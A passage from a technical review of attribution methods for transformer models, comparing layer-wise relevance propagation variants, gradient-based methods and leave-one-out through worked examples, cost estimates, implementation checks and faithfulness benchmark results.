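For example, if two tokens have attention scores of 2 and 1 and values of 3 and 1, the attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 0.731·3 + 0.269·1 = 2.462. This example also uses 2.462 as the relevance to divide.

| Receives relevance | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 2.193 | 2.193 | 1.097 |
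| Value of token 2 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.134 |
| Key of token 1 | 0.786 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Key of token 2 | −0.393 | 0 | −0.098 |
| Query | 0.393 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Sum | 3.248 | 2.462 | 1.428 |

Gradient times input attributes too much in this example. Ali and colleagues prove that, for centred inputs, the error in an attention head depends on twice the covariance between the scores and the values. The covariance here is 0.393, and the excess is twice that, 0.786. If high scores went to low values instead, the total attribution would be too small.

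CP-LRP conserves the output exactly, while AttnLRP loses 42% of it, all at softmax, which receives relevance of 1.231 and passes on only 0.197. Some loss is sensible, since scores of zero would give equal weights and an output of 2, so the actual scores raise the output by only 0.462. But the size of the loss depends on the head. If both values were equal, changing the weights could not affect the output, yet the weights would still receive half of the output's relevance, and softmax would absorb all of that half.

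AttnLRP's scores are also those of gradient times input, multiplied by ½ for the values and ¼ for the keys and the query. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a modified gradient of this kind to explain forecasts.

Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP predicts the effect of removing a token. Removing token 2 from the attention head gives token 1 a weight of 1 and raises the output from 2.462 to 3, so leave-one-out gives token 2 a score of −0.538. CP-LRP gives it 0.269, and AttnLRP gives it 0.036 for its value and key together. AttnLRP comes closer because the key's negative relevance reflects the weight that attention to token 2 takes away from token 1.

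The derivative of softmax also brings back the saturation problem. With scores of 10 and 5, the first weight is 0.993 and the output is 2.987. Setting the first score to zero would lower the output by 1.97, but the score times its derivative is only 0.13, and AttnLRP assigns half of that. A head that attends almost entirely to one token therefore passes back very little relevance through its scores, even if those scores determine which token it attends to.

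The lost relevance can affect comparisons between totals. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) adds up AttnLRP scores over image or audio tokens and over text tokens to measure how much a model relies on each. The ratio of these totals partly depends on how much relevance softmax absorbs along the route to each type of token.

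### Gated feed-forward layers

Many language models replace the single activation function of the feed-forward block with a gate:

h = SiLU(g) · u

Both g and u are weighted sums of the block's input. SiLU(g) controls how much of u passes through. AttnLRP's existing rules cover this layer. The product rule sends half of the relevance to u and half to SiLU(g), and the identity rule passes SiLU(g)'s half on to g. One can also hold SiLU(g) constant and send all the relevance to u, as CP-LRP does with attention weights.

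Suppose that one input sets g to 1 and another sets u to 2. Then h = 0.731 · 2 = 1.462.

| Method | Input to the gate | Input to u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split and identity rule | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| Gate held constant | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| Gradient times input | 1.855 | 1.462 | 3.317 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.803 | 0.659 | 1.462 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.462 | 1.462 | 2.924 |

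Leave-one-out assigns each input the full output because the product is zero when either is removed. The equal split also gives the inputs equal relevance, but it conserves the total. It is close to integrated gradients here, but the result of repeated equal splits depends on how the program groups the factors, as in the earlier example of x₁·x₂·x₃.

Achtibat and colleagues found the largest difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP in Mixtral 8x7b, which has gated layers and a mixture of experts. In a mixture of experts, a small network with a softmax sets how much each of several feed-forward networks contributes. When they asked the model questions about short texts, the token with the highest relevance belonged to the correct answer in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, which they describe as using only standard attention layers, the figures were 94% and 91%. The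 test assumes that the model relies only on the answer's own words, an assumption they admit is not entirely accurate.

For the image transformer ViT-B-16, the rule for the weighted sums mattered much more than the rule for attention. On a deletion test where higher is better, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, while AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the gamma rule. Comparing AttnLRP with the original CP-LRP, which uses the epsilon rule, would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the attention rules.

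A similar choice arises in state-space models such as Mamba, which read a sequence by updating a memory and compute some of the coefficients for each update from the current input. Holding these coefficients constant turns the update into a weighted sum, and MambaLRP adapts LRP to such models along these lines.

### The comparison on BERT

You et al. compared the two sets of rules on BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer, after training for two tasks. The tasks were to classify short sentences from SST and longer film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time so that the model could not attend to it.

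They also removed tokens cumulatively. If an attribution ranks the tokens well, the output should stay high when the least relevant tokens are removed first and fall quickly when the most relevant are removed first. The table gives a summary score for each order and the difference between the two scores, where a larger difference is better.

| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Difference |
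|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP does slightly better on the removal test. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on the removal test and the correlations with leave-one-out are practically equal. The IMDB results therefore do not fit the SST pattern, which You et al. describe as general. They suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features, which may explain the small gain in correlation.

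Leave-one-out does worse than both LRP variants on the removal test, by a wide margin on IMDB. It scores each token by removing it while all the others remain, so it can give a low score to a token whose opinion is repeated elsewhere in the review. For IMDB, You et al. also removed tokens in blocks of 16 but computed leave-one-out for single tokens. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore not enough to show that an attribution is unfaithful.

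To locate the disagreement, they used CP-LRP's treatment of attention in some layers and AttnLRP's in the rest. The table shows the correlations with leave-one-out.

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

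On SST, the middle and late layers account for most of the gain, and changing only layers 7 to 12 works slightly better than changing all of them. The best single layer to change is layer 10, which raises the correlation to 0.32. On IMDB, the effect is small, and changing only the last three layers makes the agreement worse. The support for holding attention weights constant in later layers therefore comes mainly from one dataset and one model.

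You et al. propose two ways in which the softmax rule may cause errors. One is a structural bias. Softmax produces equal weights even when the scores contain no evidence, so LRP may spread relevance evenly over irrelevant tokens. AttnLRP's formula gives only limited support for this explanation. If all the scores are zero, the factor s_i makes their relevance zero too, so any evenly spread relevance must come through the values.

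Linearisation error, the other proposed cause, is more convincing. The rule uses the slope of softmax at the current scores, but removing a token is a large change. With scores of 5 and 5 and values of 3 and 1, setting the first score to zero lowers the output by 0.99, while the slope predicts a fall of 2.5. In the earlier example with scores of 10 and 5, the slope predicts far too small a change.

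However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the product rule. Holding the attention weights constant removes the derivative of softmax, but it also sends all of the relevance to the values, whereas the equal split sends them only half. A fairer test of softmax would keep the equal split and change only the softmax rule.

### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this information should also receive relevance. It treats the input as pairs of a token and its position, and adds rules for position to those of AttnLRP.

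Some models add a position vector P to the word's embedding E before the first layer. The epsilon rule then divides the relevance of the sum in proportion:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(P + E)

If the word contributes 0.6 and the position 0.2 to an entry in the sum of their embeddings, and that entry has a relevance of 0.8, the position receives a relevance of 0.2. Bakish and colleagues prove that ignoring this share violates conservation. Whether earlier methods ignore it depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues use the embedding with the position already added as the input, so their scores include both shares.

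Llama and many other recent models use rotary encoding instead. In every layer, it rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another factor in a product and give it half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. This requires a method that propagates relevance through the attention scores. CP-LRP gives the queries and keys no relevance, so the rotation would receive none either.

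The method scores each token by adding its positive relevance from the embedding to its positive position relevance from every layer, discarding the negative parts. The individual rules conserve relevance in the sense proved in the paper, but the final scores no longer add up to the output and can't show evidence against it.

They report that the method significantly outperformed AttnLRP on language models, including LLaMA 3, and on image transformers. In some cases, position relevance alone did better than established methods. This suggests that position relevance contains useful information, particularly in images, where their maps covered more of the object. But readers can't tell from a combined score whether a word mattered because of its meaning or its position, so it makes sense to report the two parts separately when that distinction matters.

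### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes the backward pass differently. A language model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the model's final vector and a fixed vector for that token. The paper's method, LTP, takes this fixed vector as the target and propagates it backwards, giving each point in the network its own target t. The score of any component, such as a word's embedding or an attention head's output, is the dot product of its vector and the target at that point.

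At each block, the target keeps its previous value, because the block adds its result to the existing vector, and gains a term for the route through the block:

t_below = t_above + g(t_above)

For a gated layer, g combines one route through u and another through the gate. For attention, it combines routes through the values, queries and keys. LTP holds the normalisation divisor constant, replaces the slope of SiLU with SiLU(g)/g, and uses the derivative of softmax, following Achtibat and colleagues. It also multiplies each route by a weight, and the weights for each block sum to 1.

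LTP's default weights are ½ for each route through a gated layer, ½ for the values, and ¼ each for the queries and keys. AttnLRP's equal splits produce the same factors in the examples above. With these weights, LTP's formulas match AttnLRP written as a modified gradient, apart from stabilizers and any biases. Jantsch and colleagues call LTP a novel framework, but their main comparisons do not include AttnLRP as a baseline.

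LTP's adjustable weights make it possible to test the equal split. With all the weight on the values and on u, LTP treats attention as CP-LRP does. Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights on Known 1000, a collection of factual sentences for the model to complete. Attributions to input tokens were most faithful with 50% to 70% of the weight on the values and u. For individual neurons and attention heads, the best share was about 20%, with the rest on gates, queries and keys. They chose 50% as a compromise. These results suggest that no fixed division of a product is best for every purpose, even within one model.

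They also measured how much relevance the softmax rule loses. On 200 examples from Known 1000, each layer absorbed about 2.3%, which they describe as a small proportion, but the losses accumulate. If the 2.3% is a share of the original relevance, a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B would lose about 74%. This fits their measurement at the input, where the average gap between the summed scores and the logit was 0.73 on a normalised scale. For gradient times input, the gap was 1.01, as expected if its scores summed to almost zero.

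## What each method costs to run and to implement

The compute needed for an attribution depends mainly on how many forward and backward passes the method runs. A backward pass that computes derivatives only for activations and inputs takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because each layer multiplies by its weight matrix once in both. The table lists the number of passes needed for one explanation of a 1,000-token text, with 50 steps for integrated gradients (IG) and 50 noisy copies for SmoothGrad.

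| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, gradient times input, LRP | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| IG, SmoothGrad | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001 |

Leave-one-out therefore takes about ten times as much compute as IG and 500 times as much as LRP. Estimating Shapley values from random orderings of the features takes even more. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that the compute required grows with both the number of features and the number of orderings, so 25 orderings of 1,000 tokens would take about 25,000 forward passes.

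The ranking changes for explaining many outputs of the same input. Leave-one-out's forward passes give the drop in every logit at once, but LRP and the gradient need a separate backward pass for each logit. For 1,000 logits, LRP would need one forward pass and 1,000 backward passes, the same total as leave-one-out.

### Batching and memory

The 50 inputs on IG's path are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process them as a batch. The same is true of SmoothGrad's noisy copies and leave-one-out's shortened texts. Batching saves time if a single input would leave part of the GPU idle. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so it helps little when one long text already keeps the GPU busy.

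Batching also uses more memory. A forward pass on its own can discard a layer's activations once later layers no longer need them, but a backward pass needs many of them again. A batch of 50 inputs has 50 sets of activations to store. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a method that changes attention scores and needs only forward passes, attributes the high memory use of gradient-based methods to the backward pass. A program can reduce that memory use by discarding some activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass. The paper is therefore too pessimistic when it says there is little room for improvement even in gradient times input, the gradient-based method that uses the least memory.

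### Choosing the number of IG steps

Because exact IG scores add up to F(x) − F(x̃), the relative error of the total shows whether 50 steps are enough:

|Σ_i IG_i − (F(x) − F(x̃))| / |F(x) − F(x̃)|

If the error is above a chosen tolerance, such as 1%, one can double the number of steps and try again. The check requires at most two extra forward passes, to compute the outputs at the baseline and the input.

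For the tanh network, 50 steps give a total that is 2.7% too low, because the formula used so far evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, where the network is flatter than at the start. Evaluating it at the middle of each step is much more accurate here. Ten steps, with α = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, give a total of 0.8910. The exact value is 0.8909, so the error is about 0.01%, compared with 1.3% for a hundred steps evaluated at their ends. The gain is likely to be smaller for deep ReLU networks, whose gradients jump along the path.

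The total can also be correct when individual scores are wrong, because their errors can cancel. Comparing each score before and after doubling the number of steps can help reveal these errors.

### Measured times

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on IMDb film reviews. The table gives the average seconds per review for two language models. ReAGent and Value Zeroing are slow because they repeatedly make replacements and rerun the model.

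| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| IG | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

DeepLIFT took 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as the gradient, which is close to the ratio of their passes (three to two). IG took ten to eleven times as long as the gradient.

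*MambaLRP* (2024) timed a smaller model, Mamba-130M, on one 40 GB A100 GPU without batching. Gradient times input took 0.034 seconds, while SmoothGrad took 0.979 and IG 0.974, both about 29 times as long. In a second set of timings, gradient times input and IG each took over twenty times longer than in the first, and IG still took about 30 times as long as gradient times input. The paper describes its own LRP method's runtime as comparable to that of gradient times input.

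### Why LRP code can be slower than its pass count

LRP has not always run this close to the gradient's speed. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* reports additional computation that depends on the implementation and stays within an order of magnitude of the original computation. A slowdown of several times would still leave LRP faster than IG with 50 steps, but much slower than one would expect from two passes.

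The extra time comes from computing relevance explicitly at every layer. For one weighted sum, the epsilon rule in matrix form is

R_below = a ⊙ Wᵀ(R_above / (z + ε·sign(z)))

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient needs only the multiplication by Wᵀ. An explicit LRP program also divides by z and multiplies by a, and if it has not kept z, it has to compute the weighted sum again. The alpha-beta rule needs separate sums for positive and negative terms, which adds further matrix multiplications.

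Toolboxes such as Zennit and LXT implement layer-wise relevance propagation by overriding PyTorch's normal backward pass. According to Arras and colleagues, LXT replaces the backward function of every layer, including the weighted sums, for which the ordinary gradient code would have been enough.

### LRP in a few changed lines

The alternative is to use the modified gradient from the earlier proof. The programmer rewrites a few layers so that their outputs stay the same but their derivatives change, and PyTorch's automatic differentiation then computes the modified gradient. In the pseudocode, `const` stands for PyTorch's `detach`, which keeps a value but makes its derivative zero.

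```
activation(z)      = z * const(f(z) / z)
rms_norm(x)        = scale * x / const(rms(x))
attention(q, k, v) = const(softmax(q kᵀ / √d)) v

x = embeddings of the tokens
y = logit to explain, from the rewritten model
g = derivative of y with respect to x
relevance of token t = sum of x[t] * g[t]
```

This is CP-LRP with the identity rule for activation functions. When z is zero, the ratio f(z)/z is undefined, so the code should return a constant zero. This loses no relevance for GELU or SiLU, because the neuron's activation is also zero and it has no relevance to pass on. Writing GELU as `z * const(Φ(z))` and SiLU as `z * const(sigmoid(z))` also avoids the division.

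AttnLRP leaves the derivative of softmax alone but splits the relevance of products equally. Arras and colleagues found that this rule also fits into one line:

```
product(a, b) = 0.5 * a * b + const(0.5 * a * b)
```

For a = 2 and b = 3, the result is still 6, but the derivative with respect to a is 1.5 instead of 3. Gradient times input then gives each factor a score of 3, half of the total.

Arras and colleagues prove that the rewritten layers reproduce the explicit rules for weighted sums, activation functions, products, normalisation and softmax when the stabilizer ε is zero. They also give a rewrite for the z⁺ rule, which replaces a weighted sum z with z⁺ · const(z/z⁺), where z⁺ is the sum of the positive terms. For terms of 3 and −1, this gives 3 · const(2/3) = 2, and only the 3 receives relevance. The z⁺ rule still requires extra arithmetic, because an ordinary forward pass does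 not compute z⁺.

In its developers' tests on V100 and A100 GPUs, LRPx, an implementation of AttnLRP, processed the first 1,000 sentences of a grammar dataset faster than LXT. The median speedup was between 1.83 and 1.98 for BERT-base and between 1.54 and 1.61 for Llama-3.2-1B. Much of LXT's running time was therefore avoidable, but these figures don't measure how close LRPx's running time is to the plain gradient's.

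The attention code above can use a lot of memory on long texts because it stores the full matrix of attention weights. Many programs avoid storing it by calculating attention in one fused operation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, the attention weights take up about 2 GB for 1,000 tokens and about 205 GB for 10,000 tokens, at two bytes per number. With CP-LRP, one can keep the fused operation by applying `const` to q and k before it. This also makes the attention weights constant, because they depend only on q and k.

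### A rule for every operation

Automatic differentiation libraries already include derivatives for their operations, so gradient saliency and IG work on a new model without further programming. For LRP, someone has to choose a rule for each kind of operation and apply it in the right place. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) lists the models that LXT supported at the time: Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and Vision Transformers. Each new architecture required its own adaptation, even when it only combined familiar operations in a new way.

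The modified-gradient form reduces this work because weighted sums need no changes, but it makes omissions harder to notice. If the programmer forgets a normalisation layer, PyTorch uses the ordinary derivative there, and the program still returns plausible-looking scores without an error message.

### DynamicLRP

Lee and colleagues propose DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of rules for whole layers. During a forward pass, PyTorch records these operations in a computation graph so that it can calculate derivatives later. DynamicLRP follows this graph from the output back to the input and processes each operation after all its relevance has arrived.

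One difficulty in implementing LRP is that PyTorch stores only the values needed to compute derivatives. The derivative of a + b is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch doesn't store a and b for the backward pass, but LRP needs both values to split the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the split and creates a placeholder, called a promise. It then searches further back along the graph for a stored value from which it can recompute the missing one. For example, if a is the transpose of a stored matrix, DynamicLRP transposes that matrix again. Once it has recovered both a and b, it splits the relevance and passes it through the operations it had skipped.

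Residual connections, which add a block's output to its input, can make two such searches wait for each other. DynamicLRP resolves this by letting a search run ahead to fetch values while holding back the relevance. It can also save the search paths and reuse them for later inputs to the same architecture.

Across 15 models for images, text and audio, the rules covered 31,464 of 31,465 operations in the graphs. The exception was in Wav2Vec2, a speech model. An operation counts as covered if a rule exists for it, whether or not the rule is a good one.

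For addition, Lee and colleagues divide relevance in proportion to the absolute values |a| and |b| of the two terms, so a negative term can receive positive relevance. Bach and colleagues had pointed out this problem in 2015. Transformers have two residual additions in every layer, so DynamicLRP and the modified-gradient code can give different scores for the same model even if they use the same attention rules.

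Lee and colleagues prove that DynamicLRP's running time grows with the size of the graph in the same way as an ordinary backward pass. No operation belongs to more than one search, so the searches recompute each operation at most once. The bound allows a constant factor, so DynamicLRP could still take several times as long as a gradient. The extra memory is at most proportional to the number of promises times the size of the largest stored activation. The share of operations that can create promises ranged from 8% in a fine-tuned Flan-T5 to 36% in VGG-16.

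Alasad's *autoLRP* (2026), another PyTorch library, also works on the computation graph, but it replaces a few operations with versions that save the otherwise missing activations during the forward pass. This uses memory to avoid recomputation. The library has ready-made settings for CP-LRP and AttnLRP. If an operation has no rule, it stops with an error, which is safer than silently using the ordinary derivative.

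### Checking an implementation

The first check for the modified-gradient form is to compare the logits of the original and rewritten models. They should agree up to rounding error, because `const` changes only derivatives.

The next check is whether relevance is conserved with all the biases set to zero, including those in normalisation layers, so that they can't absorb any of it. With the ratios, normalisation divisors and attention weights held constant, the network is then a weighted sum of its inputs. Gradient times input gives each term of that sum exactly, so the scores must add up to the new logit. The altered model may make nonsensical predictions, but this doesn't affect the test. The biases have to be restored before the program is used to explain the model's predictions.

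If the programmer changes the derivative of the output neuron in the tanh network, which has no biases, but forgets to change those of the hidden neurons, the scores become 0.088 and 0.246. They add up to 0.334 instead of 0.891, so the check exposes the mistake.

Relevance can still be lost in two places after the biases are removed. Softmax absorbs relevance under AttnLRP, so the scores may not add up to the logit, and one has to test the other layers separately or hold the attention weights constant. Position vectors added to the word embeddings also receive some relevance, which will be missing from the total if the program scores only the words.

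Checking conservation won't reveal every error. In a gated layer, a programmer who means to hold the gate constant may hold the other factor constant by mistake. All the relevance then goes to the wrong input, but the total is still correct. Working out the scores of one small layer by hand would reveal this. A programmer can also test the epsilon rule on a ReLU network, where the LRP scores should match ordinary gradient times input for every feature when ε is negligible.

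## Tests of faithfulness and their results

An attribution is faithful if its scores predict how the output changes when features or internal components change. A program can follow its LRP rules exactly and still produce unfaithful scores. Researchers test faithfulness by removing features in the order of their scores, comparing the scores with evidence whose location they already know, or changing components inside the network. Randomisation tests can't establish faithfulness, because they show only that an attribution depends on the network's weights.

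### Removing features in order

You and colleagues' comparison on BERT included a removal test, which removes the features one after another in order of their scores. A common summary of such a test uses the areas under two output curves, one for each order of removal:

ΔA = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first)

A higher ΔA is better, and a random order scores about zero.

In the tanh network, removing x₁ first takes the output from 0.891 to 0.432 and then to 0. Removing x₂ first takes it from 0.891 to 0.746 and then to 0. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the areas are 0.439 and 0.596. All methods that rank x₁ first therefore score 0.157, and all those that rank x₂ first score −0.157. LRP, integrated gradients (IG) and the Shapley value tie because the test uses only the ranking of the scores, not their sizes. Gradient times input fails, although its scores measure sensitivity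 correctly. The test by Ancona and colleagues, in which LRP failed on sigmoid and softplus networks, does use the sizes, because it correlates the scores with the drops in the output.

A network needs a value for every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. An example is the linear model y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 2), with data in which x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 1.5.

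| Feature removed | Output if zero replaces it | Output if its average replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| x₁ | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ | 3 | 6 |

The attributions are 3 and 4 with a zero baseline, so x₂ ranks first. They are 3 and 1 with the averages as the baseline, so x₁ ranks first. Both attributions are exact, but each ranking scores better on the test that replaces features with its own baseline values. A test that replaces features with zeros therefore tends to give better scores to LRP, gradient times input and zero-baseline IG than to IG with another baseline.

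Removal also produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as a review with half its words missing. The output may then fall because the input is strange rather than because evidence is missing. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference ΔA to reduce this problem. If the broken text itself lowers the output by the same amount for each missing word, both curves fall equally and ΔA does not change.

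This correction is incomplete, because removing some features disrupts the form of the input more than removing others. For example, removing the marker at the start of a text could disrupt a language model whatever the question, and a method that ranks the marker highly would score better as a result. Jantsch and colleagues avoid this case in their test on factual sentences by leaving special tokens in place.

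### Recent removal results

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared LRP with gradient-based methods on models that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Cell2Sentence is a language model that reads a cell as a list of gene names, sorted from most to least active. scGPT reads each gene together with a number for its activity. The table gives ΔA for the logit of the predicted cell type.

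| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights constant | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules for attention | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| IG | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Both LRP variants beat both gradient-based methods on all three models. IG nearly matched them on the first model but did little better than a random order on the second. On scGPT its score was strongly negative, so removing the genes it ranked lowest hurt the prediction more than removing those it ranked highest. An unsuitable baseline could cause such a reversal, but the paper reports neither the baseline nor the number of steps.

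Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tuned LRP more than IG, because they used this same test to choose the LRP rules for each model. That tuning can't explain the whole gap on Gemma2-2B and scGPT, where even the weaker LRP variant was far ahead of IG, but it makes LRP's small lead on Pythia-410M unconvincing. Rezaei Jafari had also developed earlier LRP methods, including MambaLRP.

Jantsch and colleagues, who are not among LRP's original developers, tested their Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) against IG on several language models. They did not include AttnLRP, but LTP with its default weights is nearly the same method, so the results are also evidence about LRP. They first replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, which should lower the probability of the correct next token. They then kept only the top-ranked tokens and replaced the rest, which should keep that probability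 high. The table gives the area under the second probability curve minus the area under the first for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The datasets were Known 1000, the IMDb film reviews and SQuAD, which consists of questions about a paragraph.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
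| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Gradient times input was no better than a random order on Known 1000 and IMDb. IG did better than both simple gradient methods on every dataset, but it never beat the average attention weights, which require no backward pass. LTP also scored higher than IG on every dataset tested with Llama 2, Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

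LTP did not score highest in every test. On Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B, it scored 15.8, compared with 20.5 for DePass, a method that splits the activations into contributions during a forward pass. On IMDb with Llama 2, LTP scored 26.3, compared with 31.9 for average attention weights.

These tests create especially unnatural inputs. When only a few tokens remain, the model receives a sequence of almost all zero vectors, which do not correspond to any word. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that this may produce artefacts, so they also compared LTP with interventions on attention heads.

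### Comparison with known evidence

In some grammatical cases, people know which word should determine a model's prediction. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys". An attribution for the model's preference for "are" over "is" should therefore highlight "keys" and not "cabinet".

Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of about 29,000 natural sentences on this principle and used an automatic parser to find the subjects. They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and scored only sentences for which the model chose the right form. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit, another method that divides the logit among tokens, holds the attention weights constant but does not trace contributions back through the feed-forward blocks.

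| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
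| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did best on Llama, and ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2. CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 but worse on the other models. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the results differ so much between model families. Gradient saliency tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base but was barely better than chance on Llama. Gradient times input was close to chance on GPT-2 small.

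A second metric averages the reciprocal of the highest-ranked subject token's rank. Gradient saliency scored slightly higher than AttnLRP on BERT-base, with 0.718 against 0.705. For gradient saliency, Arras and colleagues tried two ways of combining a token's derivatives and reported the better one.

They left out IG and SmoothGrad, however, citing the extra computation and the lack of a criterion for choosing a baseline or an amount of noise when the right answer is unknown. Every user of IG has to choose a baseline under this difficulty, and they could have fixed a reasonable one in advance. Without IG, the benchmark supports LRP only against the simplest gradient methods. Samek, one of its authors, also co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP.

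Another metric required positive scores for the subject and zero or negative scores for every other token. Random scores were right for half the tokens, while CP-LRP and AttnLRP were right for only 23% to 45%. Gradient saliency was right for 4% of tokens on BERT because its scores are never negative, so every token counts as evidence. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric's assumption is wrong, since other words may also support the correct verb form.

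The same doubt applies less strongly to the other metrics. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP was the best method but placed only 39% of its positive relevance on the subject. The other 61% may be error, or the model may have used other words. BERT's input also includes the words after the verb, where "their" could reveal that the subject is plural. The labels mark the word that determines the verb in English grammar, but a model may reach the right answer from different evidence.

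Labeling errors can affect results as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in the sentence as the label, even when it belonged to a different verb. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

Simulated data removes errors in the labels, but a model trained on it may still not have learned the rules of the simulation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and specified which genes regulate which. They trained a model to predict how a cell responds when an intervention changes one gene's activity, then checked whether LRP recovered the regulatory links. The relevance LRP assigned to the input identifying the changed gene matched the true links about as well as the model's predictions did. The changes in the simulated data matched the true links much better.

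Much of this gap may come from the model. Its typical error across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that predicted the same average response every time. If a model has learned the wrong links, a faithful attribution should show them. The modified VGG19 network discussed earlier avoids this ambiguity because some regions of the input image can't influence the explained output.

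The result also depends on the control. In a version of the test that revealed only some of the links, LRP clearly beat randomly chosen targets but did not significantly beat randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. LRP had identified the genes that respond strongly, but not which of them the changed gene regulates directly.

### Interventions on internal components

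Activation patching measures the effect of a component inside the model, such as an attention head. It runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. It then reruns the first prompt with the component's activation replaced by its activation from the second prompt, and records how much the output changes.

Activation patching applies the leave-one-out test to internal components, replacing each component's activation with its value from a second prompt. This value comes from a real text, so it is less artificial than a zero vector. The combination may still be unnatural, since one component carries information about a different prompt from the others. Activation patching is also slow because it needs a forward pass for each component. Patching the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B one at a time takes 1,024 passes for each pair of prompts.

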